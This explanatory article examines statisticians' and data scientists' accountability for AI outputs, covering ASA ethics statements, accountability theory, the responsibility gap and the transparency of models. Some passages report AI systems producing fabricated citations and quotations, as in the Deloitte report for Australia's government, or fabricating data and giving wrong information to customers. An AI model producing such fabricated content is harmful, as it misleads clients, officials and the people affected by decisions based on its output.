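# Professional accountability for AI outputs: what statisticians and data scientists must understand about how a model generates its output

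## The professional duty and the people it covers

Professional accountability for AI outputs is the duty of people who work with data to justify the AI models they rely on and to answer for decisions based on their outputs. For statisticians and data scientists, the most direct statement of this duty comes from the American Statistical Association (ASA), the main professional body for statistics in the United States, which published a short set of ethical principles on AI on 8 October 2024 (ASA, 2024). Under the first principle, accountability, practitioners and their organisations should be capable of "auditing and justifying the AI systems they use or help develop".

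A *model* here is a rule, usually a mathematical function, that turns an input into an output such as a score, a label, an estimate or a passage of text. Its *parameters* are the numbers that determine how it does this, such as the slope of a regression line. *Training* is the process of adjusting the parameters until the model's outputs fit example data. A *large language model* (LLM) is a model that produces text by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from a probability distribution. An *AI agent* is an LLM connected to tools, such as a program that executes code, and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task with many steps.

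The ASA gave several reasons for treating AI separately from ordinary statistical work. AI applications draw on enormous data sets, often collected in ways that damage their integrity. The models can have billions of parameters and a high risk of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new data. AI applications also often run inside autonomous systems, so their outputs can affect the world with less human judgment in between.

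### What the 2024 statement asks for

Under its accountability principle, the American Statistical Association (ASA) says that practitioners should not "rely blindly on AI and become lax in their statistical practice". They should maintain their competence and follow developments in both AI and statistics. They should also define operating constraints, which limit how people may use a system, and tell others which statistical operations AI can and cannot appropriately do. The ASA wants them to promote model governance, which consists of quality control review points, monitoring of models over time, and a plan for acting on what reviews find. At a review point, a bank might check that the share of accounts flagged for fraud has not jumped since last month, and its plan would name the person who switches the model off if it has. The ASA also makes practitioners responsible for ensuring an "appropriate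 ecosystem" for assessing and reducing risk, but does not explain the phrase.

The ASA writes that understanding how AI generates output is "important for evaluating decisions based on AI and supporting ...". This is harder to apply than the ASA's other points. The ASA says in the neighbouring sentences what practitioners "should" do, but here it only calls this understanding important. It also doesn't specify what a practitioner has to understand, which could be how models of a given type work in general, how the supplier or the practitioner trained this particular model, or why one input led to one output. These take very different amounts of effort, and a person could understand the first without understanding the last.

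The difficulty was not news to the ASA. Members of its ethics committee had written a year earlier, in *Ethical Considerations for Developing and Using Artificial Intelligence in Statistical Practice*, in Amstat News (2023), the association's magazine, that most existing AI algorithms are black boxes, with a decision process too complex to explain in a way that people can easily understand. Much of the 2024 wording on competence and model governance already appears in that article. The sentence about understanding how AI generates output does not. If the committee members were right about black boxes, the new sentence cannot sensibly demand a complete account of the mechanism, and the ASA has not said what smaller amount would be enough. (US actuaries have a modelling standard that is more specific on this point.)

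### The Guidelines behind the statement

The 2024 statement refers practitioners to the American Statistical Association's much longer *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022). The ASA adopted its first guidelines in 1995. The current version has 60 items under eight principles, plus an appendix of 12 items for organisations, and does not mention AI by name.

It applies to AI through its definition of statistical practice, which is based on what a person does. Statistical practice includes designing the collection of data, summarising, processing, analysing, interpreting or presenting data, and developing or deploying a model or algorithm. Anyone who does these things is a statistical practitioner, "regardless of job title, profession, level, or field of degree". Amstat News (2023) described the change as a broadening to cover everyone who uses statistical practices in any domain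 or role, including data science and analytics. A software engineer who deploys a classifier is therefore a practitioner. So is a marketing analyst who has never taken a statistics course but uses an LLM to sort ten thousand customer comments into themes and presents the counts.

The definition is less clear about people who only use a statistical output, such as a loan officer who reads a credit score and turns an applicant down. The Guidelines suggest that the officer is better classed as a stakeholder, because the ASA also recognises stakeholders, the people who fund, contribute to, use or are affected by statistical practice. The practitioner is then whoever chose the score, set the cut-off and told the officer what it meant. The officer does interpret data in a loose sense, and the ASA's list of activities is open-ended because it begins with "such as", but if reading a score were enough,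 the duty would fall on most office workers.

Two of the eight principles matter most for AI outputs. Under Principle A, on professional integrity and accountability, practitioners accept "full responsibility for their own work". Before taking on a task, they assess whether they have, or can attain, the competence to do it. They do not deliver work that they are not qualified to do or would not be willing to have peer reviewed. Willingness to have the work reviewed is a useful test for AI-assisted work, and an analyst who would be embarrassed if a colleague asked where a number came from has probably failed it.

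Under Principle B, on the integrity of data and methods, practitioners should seek to understand and mitigate the limitations, defects and biases of what they use, and tell others how these affect the results. The ASA also includes an item for any model that repeatedly informs or implements decisions, and it fits deployed AI closely. Practitioners should develop or carry out plans to validate the model's assumptions and assess its performance over time, and consider in advance the criteria for its failure and retirement. They should also promptly correct substantive errors discovered after publication or implementation.

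Principle B and the 2024 statement call for different kinds of understanding. Principle B calls for understanding what is wrong, or might be wrong, with a method. A practitioner can learn a good deal about that from the outside, for instance by testing a model on groups of patients for whom the right answer is known. The 2024 statement calls for understanding how the output comes about, which sounds like knowledge of the model's internal workings. Probably the most important question the two documents leave open is whether a good understanding of a method's flaws can substitute for understanding how it produces its output.

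### What force the two documents have

The American Statistical Association (ASA) expects all statistical practitioners to follow its Guidelines and to encourage others to do the same, and it calls exploiting gaps in the text unprofessional. This wording is firmer than the description of an earlier version by Marcia Levenstein (2017), of the drug company Pfizer, who called it a framework for behaviour and "not a rigid set of rules". Under its charge, however, the ASA's Committee on Professional Ethics, which maintains the Guidelines, has no authority to act on, rule on or arbitrate ethical matters, so a client who believes that a statistician has relied blindly on a model cannot get a ruling from it.

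The American Statistical Association (ASA) has more leverage over people who hold its credentials. Since April 2026 it has offered a voluntary certification in data science. Its *Disciplinary Matters* allows the Board to revoke a certificate for a specified period if the holder has wilfully acted against the interests of the association or the profession, which includes not complying with the Guidelines. Members who apply for the entry-level accreditation, Graduate Statistician, agree to abide by the Guidelines. The accreditation rules also make the statistician, not the ASA, responsible for the work.

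The definition of a practitioner includes people who are neither members nor credential holders, but they have no certificate to lose. It is mostly up to others to hold them to the Guidelines. The ASA describes the aim as promoting accountability by informing those who rely on statistical practice "of the standards they should expect", and the appendix says organisations should expect both employees and vendors to adhere. An employer can write the Guidelines into a job description, and a buyer can write them into a contract. Where nobody has done so, a client or a journalist can still judge the work against a public standard, which puts some pressure on the practitioner but carries no penalty.

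The 2024 statement is weaker still. It uses "should", "should seek to" and "are encouraged to", and the ASA says the principles "can serve as a guideline".

### Tractenberg's criticism, and the case for a short text

Rochelle Tractenberg of Georgetown University argued in *Ethical Statistical Practice and Ethical AI* (2024) that this weakness was avoidable. Tractenberg, who reviewed the statement before it went to the ASA's Board, made two main complaints.

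In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents on ethical AI and grouped their contents under eight themes. The ASA built its statement on three of them: accountability, transparency and fairness. It gave no heading to the other five: privacy, safety and security, human control over the technology, the responsibility of professionals, and the promotion of human values. Tractenberg feared readers would conclude that there is not much to ethical AI, and showed in a table that items in the 2022 Guidelines already support all eight themes.

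Tractenberg also wrote that the ASA's statement of AI principles has limited authority to assert its contents as duties, because it has no relation to the Guidelines beyond a link. The Guidelines set out obligations, and the AI principles would have been obligations too if the ASA had derived them from the Guidelines, by arguing that developing and deploying a model is statistical practice and that the existing duties therefore apply.

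Both complaints are partly right. The headings cover three themes, but the American Statistical Association also names privacy, safety and human oversight among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and its point about competence is a point about professional responsibility. "Only a link" is also too strong for the published text, in which the ASA repeats the Guidelines' definition of statistical practice and adds that the Guidelines "also apply to the use of AI". Tractenberg may have had an earlier draft in mind. However, the ASA did not connect any of its points to a particular principle or item. It calls understanding "important" without referring practitioners to the item in Principle A about competence to execute a task, or to the duty in Principle B to understand the limitations of a method, which would have strengthened the statement.

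There is a reasonable case for keeping the statement brief, but it does not explain the missing references, since adding "see Principles A and B" would have taken only five words. According to Tractenberg, the ASA's committees on professional ethics and on computing drafted the statement jointly, and it needed to be brief. Seventy-two items are a lot for a busy analyst to remember. What appears to be a reader's comment on Amstat News' *Board Approves Accreditation Guidelines* said an earlier version read like a short course and suggested condensing it to basic principles. A separate statement also let the ASA address AI without waiting for the next full revision of the Guidelines.

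### Revision, and other societies

The next edition of the Guidelines is the obvious place to fix this. In June 2025, the American Statistical Association's *Update to the ASA Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2025) asked members for suggestions through a survey and gave the revision cycle as five years, which suggests the next edition is due in 2027. The ASA's *Global Ethics Day Presentation and Activity Overview* included an invitation to the same survey, which gave AI as its example of how the situations that ethics has to cover keep changing.

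No revised version of the Guidelines seems to have appeared in 2026. The summary of the Board's April meeting in Amstat News (2026) records no action on them, though the Board did begin work on a strategic plan for AI. The draft objectives in the American Statistical Association's *AI Strategic Plan Comments* cover advocacy, a white paper on the statistics curriculum, and the culture of the profession, but not revision of the Guidelines. As of autumn 2026, Amstat News' page of related articles, *ethical guidelines for statistical practice*, listed neither a new version nor a public draft. That is weak evidence, since a committee can work on a draft for a long time before announcing it. In March, *Statistics and AI*, by ASA executive director Ron Wasserstein (2026), still directed members to the 2024 statement.

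The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), which represents a neighbouring profession, has acted sooner. Its *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (March 2026) put forward new or expanded duties of disclosure and responsibility, partly because of the growing use of AI.

In Britain, the Royal Statistical Society worked with the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries on a guide to ethical data science, which covers AI-assisted work. Wasserstein quoted a prediction from the society's later report, *AI is Statistics*, that AI will require "everyone to think more like statisticians". This is close to the position of the ASA, which defines statisticians by activity and so extends their duties to everyone who does the work. The International Statistical Institute's Declaration on Professional Ethics, first adopted in 1985, includes professional competence among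 its principles and is meant more to inform a statistician's judgment than to bind it.

### Building, buying and delegating

The ASA's phrase "use or help develop" covers two situations that put a practitioner in quite different positions, and a third has since become common. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to return within thirty days of going home.

A statistician at the hospital may *build a model*, training it on past admissions. She chooses the data, decides how to handle missing records, and can inspect every parameter. If a doctor asks why the model leaves out patients who moved away, she can find out, because she or a colleague made that choice. Nearly all of Principle B applies to her directly.

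If the hospital instead *uses a supplier's model*, the statistician sees only the inputs the hospital sends, the scores that come back, and whatever the supplier discloses. She may not know which hospitals' records were used to train the model. She can still test the scores against what happened to the hospital's own patients, and she can refuse to recommend a product whose supplier will not answer questions. The supplier's staff are also practitioners under the ASA's definition, since they develop and deploy models, so they have professional duties too, and the hospital's own practitioners keep theirs.

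In the third situation she *has an AI agent do the analysis*. She gives it the admissions records and a question, and some minutes later she has code, tables and a written report. The agent dropped some patients, picked a method and worded the conclusion, perhaps without consulting her on any of these choices. The word "use" in the 2024 statement covers this only awkwardly, because the software has processed, analysed, interpreted and presented the data, and these are the activities by which the ASA identifies a practitioner. The committee members who wrote in Amstat News in 2023 had anticipated this problem. They argued that as practitioners delegate more work and even decisions to AI, the practitioners, "not AI", should assume responsibility and oversee the automated work.

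The situations can also overlap. If the agent answers the hospital's question by training a new readmission model, the statistician has used a supplier's LLM, whose training data she has never seen, to help develop a model whose code she did not write.

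## Accountability for an output that a machine produced

Suppose the hospital starts using its readmission model. The model gives one patient a low score, the ward skips her follow-up call because of it, and a week later she is in intensive care. Her family asks why nobody rang. The ward manager relied on the score. The statistician recommended the model and set the cut-off. An AI agent wrote most of the code, and a supplier sold the agent to the hospital. All of them had some part in the missed call, but they do not necessarily all owe the family an answer.

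### What it means to be accountable

Most of the work on defining accountability comes from political science. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can be a person such as a manager or a body such as a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. At the hospital, the statistician might be the actor and a patient safety committee the forum. The conduct is her decision to recommend the model with that cut-off, and the consequences could range from withdrawing the model to losing her job.

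Bovens holds that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, but these can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Without that possibility, the actor is only supplying information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A hospital that publishes its model's error rates on a website makes scrutiny easier, but no particular forum has to examine the rates and the hospital does not have to reply to anyone.

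In 1999 the political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into two parts. *Accountability & Society* (Ackerman, 2004) describes them as answerability, the obligation to tell others what one is doing and explain it, and enforcement, the power to impose sanctions. Schedler had public officials in mind, but *Statistical Leadership of What?* (Gorst-Rasmussen, 2026) applies the distinction to statistics. Anders Gorst-Rasmussen, a statistician at the drug company Novo Nordisk, defines answerability as owing an account of what the data support, and of the choices behind it, to someone entitled to ask for the account and to reject it. If the hospital sends the family a leaflet about its algorithm and closes the file, it has not met this definition, because the family cannot reject the account.

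By these definitions, the American Statistical Association's Guidelines give practitioners an obligation but hardly a forum, because the association's ethics committee cannot rule on a complaint. For most practitioners, the forum in practice is an employer, client, regulator or journal.

Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, while Ackerman argues that a forum can also call someone to account before or during the work, and points to US agencies that must justify new regulations before they take effect. Ackerman's version fits statistical practice better. In drug trials, statisticians sign the analysis plan before anyone knows which patients received the drug, so that others can later check when they made each choice. If a safety committee had questioned the statistician's cut-off before the model went live, it might have prevented the missed call, and that questioning seems to count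 as accountability.

### Cause, blame, liability and authorship

Causing an outcome is different from being accountable for it. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026, *Frontiers in Genetics*) gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but we do not hold small children morally responsible. We may hold the parent responsible, because the parent had a duty to supervise and helped cause the breakage by not doing so. The readmission model is in the child's position because its score was one of the causes of the missed call.

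Blame is a judgment that someone acted wrongly. A statistician who tested the model properly and warned the ward about its weak points may deserve no blame, but she still owes the committee an explanation. People who treat a request for an explanation as an accusation tend to give worse explanations, so it is useful to distinguish the two.

Liability is the legal duty to bear a penalty or pay for harm, and it can exist without fault. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. An opinion piece in the Observer cites the case as a sign that businesses cannot shift responsibility to their software. A customer can win compensation this way without learning who tested the chatbot, or whether anyone did.

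Authorship is mainly about credit, but scientific journals have tied it to accountability. As a result, people who debate whether an AI system can be an author also argue about what it takes to be accountable for a piece of work.

### Supplying an account and owing one

If the family asked an LLM to explain the low score, it would produce a fluent explanation within seconds. Gorst-Rasmussen's central claim is that a model "can supply an account, but it cannot owe one". Its output does not commit it to a position that it may later have to defend. It will not be there to answer a drug regulator's questions, it loses nothing when people remember its mistakes, and no institution backs its objections. A user who dislikes its answer can ask again and may get a different one. A manager can overrule a human statistician, but repeating the question does not remove the statistician's objection.

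Resnik and colleagues similarly conclude, but for a different reason, that AI research agents, which can carry out much of a study with little supervision, cannot be authors. They argue that these agents are not moral agents. On their account, a moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to act on them. They think this requires properties including a body, consciousness, a personal history and emotions such as shame, and they see insufficient evidence that current systems have these properties. They leave open that future systems might qualify.

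Gorst-Rasmussen's argument seems the stronger of the two for accountability. Bovens accepts organisations as actors, and courts routinely hold companies liable, even though companies have no body and feel no shame. A company can be accountable because it has officers whom a forum can summon, assets to lose and a reputation to protect. A current AI system has none of these, whether or not it has an inner life. A supplier could perhaps store everything its model said and promise to stand by it, but then the supplier would have to give the account. Resnik and colleagues might fairly reply that their topic is moral responsibility, not legal standing, and that companies act only through human beings.

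In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that AI systems cannot answer for a paper, but argues that in much medical research the human co-authors cannot either. One contributor may understand the data analysis but know little about the hypothesis, and in some large collaborations nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, which might allow AI systems to be authors; enforce it strictly, which would exclude many people they now list as authors; or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

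Resnik and colleagues reply that someone must be responsible when data turn out to be irreproducible or an analysis flawed. This explains why readers want human authors who can answer for the work, but it does not show that human authors can. Levy's last option is the most workable for statisticians, who can reasonably answer for an analysis without answering for the laboratory work that produced the data. It leaves a problem where work passes from one person to another, for example when a laboratory changes its units and the analyst does not notice.

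Analysts remain just as accountable for work when an agent does it for them. The publishing norms in *AI and authorship* make human authors solely accountable for everything they submit, including content that AI analysed or coded. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, describes scientific authorship as more a matter of authorising the text as a fair representation of the evidence than of writing it. A statistician can still authorise a report written entirely by an agent, provided she is in a position to know that it is fair.

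### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with certain machines there may be nobody left to hold responsible. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. With an ordinary machine the matter is simpler. If a car works as its manufacturer specified, we hold the driver responsible for where it goes, and if the brakes fail we may turn to the manufacturer. A machine that changes its behaviour by learning fits neither case. With a step that later writers such as *Instrumental Robots* spell out, the argument runs as follows:

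1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or foresees what a learning system will do.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

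The first premise is plausible only if it requires no more than modest control and foresight. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* gives the usual conditions as knowledge of some minimum set of facts and a minimum threshold of control. A doctor who prescribes a drug known to cause a reaction in one in a thousand patients cannot tell which patients will have it. We still expect the doctor to justify the prescription, because the doctor knew the rate and could have chosen another drug.

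The second premise is plausible only if it concerns particular outputs. Nobody at the hospital could have predicted that this patient would get a low score and then fall ill. But the statistician could have known roughly how often patients with low scores come back, and she controlled whether the ward used the score. Matthias was also thinking of machines that keep learning while in use, whereas many deployed models stop changing once training ends, so the same patient record gets the same score next month. The first premise is false if the argument is about particular outputs, and the second is false of the general behaviour of any properly tested system, so the conclusion does not follow for the readmission model.

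*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes another argument for the same conclusion, based on opacity. On this view, a doctor who does not know how an AI system reached a cancer diagnosis could not have prevented its mistake, and so lacks both the knowledge and the control that responsibility requires. This argument, too, applies only to the single output. The doctor, or whoever runs the clinic, decided to use the system for cancer diagnosis and could have decided otherwise.

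Gorst-Rasmussen gives a version of the most useful reply for practitioners. If a model is right 99% of the time, that figure describes the cases on which it was tested. Anyone who relies on the figure for a new study is claiming that the study is similar enough to the tested cases for the figure to apply. The statistician may no longer check each answer, but she has to be able to justify relying on the model.

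The reply does not apply to people who had no choice, such as a nurse whose hospital requires her to follow the score. It is weak where nobody could have tested the system in a relevant way, as with an agent given a new kind of task, although one can still ask why anybody used it. Sometimes everyone chooses carefully and a patient is still harmed by a defect that no reasonable test would have found, in which case there may be nobody to blame.

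The main dispute is over how much this remainder matters. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides writers on the subject into fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved, and deflationists, who deny that it is a genuine problem because existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. The deflationists presumably have in mind institutions such as injury compensation schemes. Others take a position between the two and propose ways to fill the gap, such as a form of vicarious responsibility for people who are morally entangled with a system.

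Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps, and on their analysis Matthias had found a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. Somebody can still owe an explanation. After a harm that no test would have predicted, the statistician can tell the safety committee what she tested, what she left out and why she thought her testing was enough. So the deflationists are probably right about answerability in ordinary statistical work, as long as someone made a considered decision to rely on the model. They are less convincing about blame, and people who have been seriously harmed often want somebody to blame.

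Resnik and colleagues reject the responsibility gap more bluntly. They argue that human users must take responsibility when an AI agent fabricates data, because it would be morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible. This is an inadequate reply to Matthias, who could agree that the situation is indefensible and say that this is his point. Their argument about recklessness is better. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct when a scientist acted recklessly, even without intending or knowing of the falsehood, and they think that using AI in research without reviewing its output would qualify. The scientist would then be at fault for failing to review the output, which was within their control. Resnik and colleagues concede that charging a scientist with misconduct carried out by an agent would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on distinguishing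 recklessness from negligence.

### Many hands

In practice, accountability more often disappears because too many people contributed to the outcome. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Several people handle each decision, those who made a rule leave before its effects appear, and an outsider cannot work out who contributed what. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s and listed the habit of blaming the computer as another obstacle to accountability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) extends her concern to AI agents, which may make responsibility so diffuse "as to lose its bite".

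The Observer piece describes how this can happen inside a company. A product launch fails because a survey reached the wrong customers. A manager had prompted a model to draft the market analysis, and a vice president had signed it off. The manager can say that he only used the tool, and the vice president can say that she approved a recommendation that looked professional. This is worse than in an ordinary chain of command because both can blame the model, which cannot dispute what they say.

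Bovens sets out four ways in which a forum can respond:

- It can hold the organisation as a whole to account.
- It can start with the person at the top, who then questions the people below.
- It can hold every member accountable for everything.
- It can try to establish what each individual did and judge them on that.

Bovens uses the fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, to show why collective accountability is unfair. It would treat the director who ordered secret accounts the same as "a simple statistician who was just collecting and processing data". He considers the individual approach the fairest and says that it is characteristic of professional accountability. The individual approach is also the most demanding, because the forum has to find out who decided what.

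Holding only the organisation to account is easier and often sufficient to get a victim compensated, but it can leave nobody inside the organisation answerable. Gorst-Rasmussen borrows the term "ethics sink" from Schmitz and Bryson for a related case, in which a statistics department produces every analysis quickly and correctly but nobody in particular answers for what the company ends up claiming.

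A workable way to divide accountability is by who could have acted differently. The practitioner can answer for choosing or recommending the model, for the tests she ran, for the cut-off, and for what she told users about the model's limits. She can also answer for going ahead without knowing about training data she had never seen, but not for the data themselves. The employer can answer for putting the model into use, for deadlines and staffing, for whom it allowed to override a score, and for what it did with warnings. The supplier can answer for how it trained the model, for defects it knew about, for later changes, and for the truth of what it told buyers, but hardly for a cut-off that the hospital chose.

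Some failures involve more than one party. Suppose the statistician tested a bought-in model in January, the supplier updated it in March, and nobody tested it again. The supplier should have announced the change, and the statistician should have said that her results applied only to the January version. The hospital is accountable for the missing retest, because only the hospital could have assigned someone to do it. Gorst-Rasmussen repeats W. Edwards Deming's 1965 recommendation that the statistician and the subject expert agree at the planning stage who is responsible for which decisions. When AI is involved, it makes sense to include the supplier in that agreement.

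### Reviewers who cannot say no

Organisations often respond to these problems by having a person approve the outputs at the end of the process. The Association for Institutional Research, whose members analyse data for universities, took the general view behind this practice in February 2026. Morn (2026) reported in *AI and the AIR Statement of Ethical Principles* that the association's board kept its existing principles, under which accountability must remain with the individuals who use the tools and verify the results. This position is sound if those individuals can verify the results.

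Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human being takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Gorst-Rasmussen applies the idea to a statistician at the end of a conveyor belt, who signs off AI analyses that she has had no chance to reconstruct. Everyone takes her signature as assurance that a statistician has looked at the work, and she is held responsible if it is wrong.

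Comparing the time a review needs with the time available is often enough to show whether the review is real. If 30 analyses arrive in a 7.5-hour working day, the reviewer has 15 minutes for each. If rebuilding the reasoning behind one takes two hours, she can properly review only three. Her signatures on the other 27 give little assurance, as both she and her employer know. The Observer piece reports a survey of 154 US market research professionals in which 90% said they spend about seven hours a week fixing AI outputs before senior leaders see them. The author conducted the survey for a company whose index the piece promotes, so the figure is weak evidence, but the complaint is believable.

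A reviewer also needs the authority to access the data, the code and the people who set the task, and to stop an output from going further. Above all, she must be able to refuse. Gorst-Rasmussen, again following Schmitz and Bryson, holds that answerability is meaningful only if the person could have chosen otherwise. A formal right of refusal may not be enough if each refusal delays a launch and the reviewer is blamed for the delay. He therefore wants statistical departments to back reasoned refusals and narrower scopes, so that the person who made the decision doesn't bear the consequences alone. A simple way to check an employer is to ask how many outputs its reviewers rejected last year and what happened to them afterwards.

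The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* reports a suggestion that research institutions may need new roles, such as AI-validation specialists. These specialists could help, but if they lack the time to check outputs or the power to refuse them, the institution is paying someone to take the blame for errors they couldn't prevent.

A reviewer who lacks these things can still be honest about the kind of opinion she is giving. Gorst-Rasmussen imagines a colleague who brings him a finished AI analysis and asks whether they can state its conclusion. He can offer an informal view, but he cannot answer for the analysis unless he can reconstruct the judgment behind it, and he has to tell the colleague which he is doing.

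### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. In July the department published the report, which reviewed a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. According to the Observer piece, the report cited sources that did not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte reportedly refunded part of its fee.

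Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's caught the errors. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed references to works he knew colleagues had not written, and told the press. Deloitte then confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. The department published a corrected version in October and said that the recommendations had not changed. The corrected version disclosed that the consultants had used a generative AI tool.

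The case only partly met Bovens's definition of accountability, because the consequences were clearer than the explanation. Deloitte was the actor, and the department, which had paid for the work, was the main forum. Deloitte faced consequences in the form of the refund and a good deal of bad publicity. The corrected report disclosed the tool, but readers did not learn who had added the references, whether anyone had tried to look them up, or who had approved the report for delivery. The firm answered as a whole, which is the corporate strategy, and the individuals were not publicly identified. That may have been fair to a junior consultant, but it does little to help the next client, who would like to know which check failed.

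The claim that the recommendations were unaffected is also somewhat suspect. If the references supported the argument, removing them should have weakened it, and if they didn't, it is odd that they were included. As the client, the department was entitled to ask Deloitte to show which evidence supported each finding and to reject a poor explanation, whereas Rudge could only complain in public.

Invented references are also the easiest kind of failure to catch, because anyone with a library catalogue can check them. The Observer piece contrasts them with a survey that reached the wrong people, where every number in the report may be correct but the conclusion is still unsound. An outsider like Rudge probably would not have found that kind of error from the published text.

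### A drug approved by agents

Most of these cases involve error, so one might hope that the need for someone to answer for the output will fade as the systems improve. Gorst-Rasmussen tests this idea with a thought experiment from Chris Harbron, another statistician in the drug industry. A drug company has AI agents analyse the data from a clinical trial, write the report and submit it. The regulator has its own agents review the submission, send back questions and decide whether to approve the drug. Harbron rejected the arrangement because the agents would almost certainly make mistakes. Gorst-Rasmussen supposes instead that the agents on both sides are flawless and that they approve the drug.

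Suppose someone later asks why the company tested the drug in this population, or why nobody pursued a certain safety signal, and the AI agents immediately give an excellent answer. Gorst-Rasmussen argues that no person has a duty to give that answer, because no person made those choices for this drug. People made them earlier, for all drugs, when they designed the system. He thinks an approval is a decision that a regulator takes responsibility for, and that correct analysis is not enough to give it authority, because its authority comes from having been open to refutation by parties with something at stake.

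One can object that he has already said who owes the account. He argues elsewhere that when people build a judgment into a system, someone is answerable for building it in, across every output. On that view, the designers at the company and the regulator owe an account of the general rules, and the head of the regulator owes an account of the decision to let agents apply them. The regulator as an organisation also remains accountable to courts and to parliament, so even here the gap in accountability is not complete.

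These people can offer a particular patient only a limited answer, though. Suppose a woman with a rare kidney condition took the drug and was harmed. The designers can tell her that the system handles safety signals by a sound rule. She objects that her condition made the signal important in a way the rule did not allow for, and that nobody considered whether this trial was an ordinary case. Even if a flawless agent would have considered this, it would be flawless only by a standard that people chose before they had heard of her. She needs to be able to put her objection to an official who has the power to reject the agents' answer, reopen the approval and withdraw the drug. If the regulator has appointed such an official, that person owes her an account.

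## How a model produces its output, stage by stage

A statistician who has to explain a model's missed prediction to a safety committee needs to know how the model produced its output, and so does an official deciding whether a drug approval should stand. They can know this in more than one sense. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency that someone might want from a computer system.

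### Three kinds of transparency

*Functional transparency* means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns an input into an output. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. At the hospital, the statistician has functional transparency if she knows that the readmission model adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the sum into a probability. She has structural transparency if she knows how the code does this, including how it handles a missing fact. She has some run transparency if she can also retrieve the record that the model received for the patient in intensive care and see that one field was blank.

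A person can understand a program's algorithm, its code, or how it runs on the hardware without understanding the other two. Creel gives the example of cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, who understood the algorithm but not the code. They knew which function they wanted to calculate and used two standard software packages to calculate it. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in their field had known about. In telescopes on high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, which neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal. These experiments therefore use circuits that detect and repair the flips.

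Models that learn from data add a complication, because there are two algorithms to know: the one that guides the training, and the procedure that comes out of it. The engineers who build a *deep neural network*, a model made of many layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, know the training algorithm thoroughly. In a smaller network they can also trace every unit's response to a single image. Creel points out that they may still be unable to say why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. (Interpretability research is an attempt to close this gap.)

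Statisticians care a great deal about the training data and the *target*, which is the quantity developers train a model to predict, but Creel's scheme has no obvious place for either. In Creel's own example of criminal risk scores, some scores use a defendant's prior arrests to estimate the chance of another offence. Where police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the score will be skewed, and nobody can see this from the algorithm or the code. Creel treats this as a matter of run transparency because the input data are part of the run. That works for the defendant's own arrest record. But if developers also trained the score to predict later arrests, because they had no record of later crimes, part of the skew was there before anyone ran the model.

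Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people sometimes apply "transparency" to the computational elements of an AI model and sometimes to the model that contains them. Data and target seem to fall under the second use, since they determine what the model represents. A practitioner can be wrong about this even after understanding every line of code.

### From hospital records to a probability

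The readmission model is a good example because a person can work through the whole calculation by hand. Suppose the statistician starts with the records of 20,000 past admissions, all from before the hospital opened its stroke unit. She can predict, without knowing anything about the algorithm, that the model will do badly on stroke patients.

Next she chooses a target, "came back within thirty days", and records it as 1 or 0 for each admission. The hospital's system only contains returns to this hospital, so a patient who went to another hospital counts as 0. So does a patient who died at home on the fifth day. A model trained on this target will tend to give reassuringly low scores to patients who are about to die, and more data of the same kind will not fix this.

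She then picks the form of the model. In a logistic regression, the model calculates the *log-odds* of a return, which is the logarithm of the probability that the patient comes back divided by the probability that she does not. Here it uses two facts, *a*, the number of admissions in the past year, and *b*, which is 1 if the patient lives alone and 0 otherwise:

log-odds = *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

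The three *w*'s are the parameters. Training finds their values using a *loss function*, which measures how bad a prediction was. The usual choice is log loss. For a patient given probability *p*, the loss is −ln(*p*) if she came back and −ln(1 − *p*) if she did not. A prediction of 0.6 for a patient who does not come back has a loss of 0.92, and a prediction of 0.9 for the same patient has a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes count for much more. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over all 20,000 admissions as small as it can.

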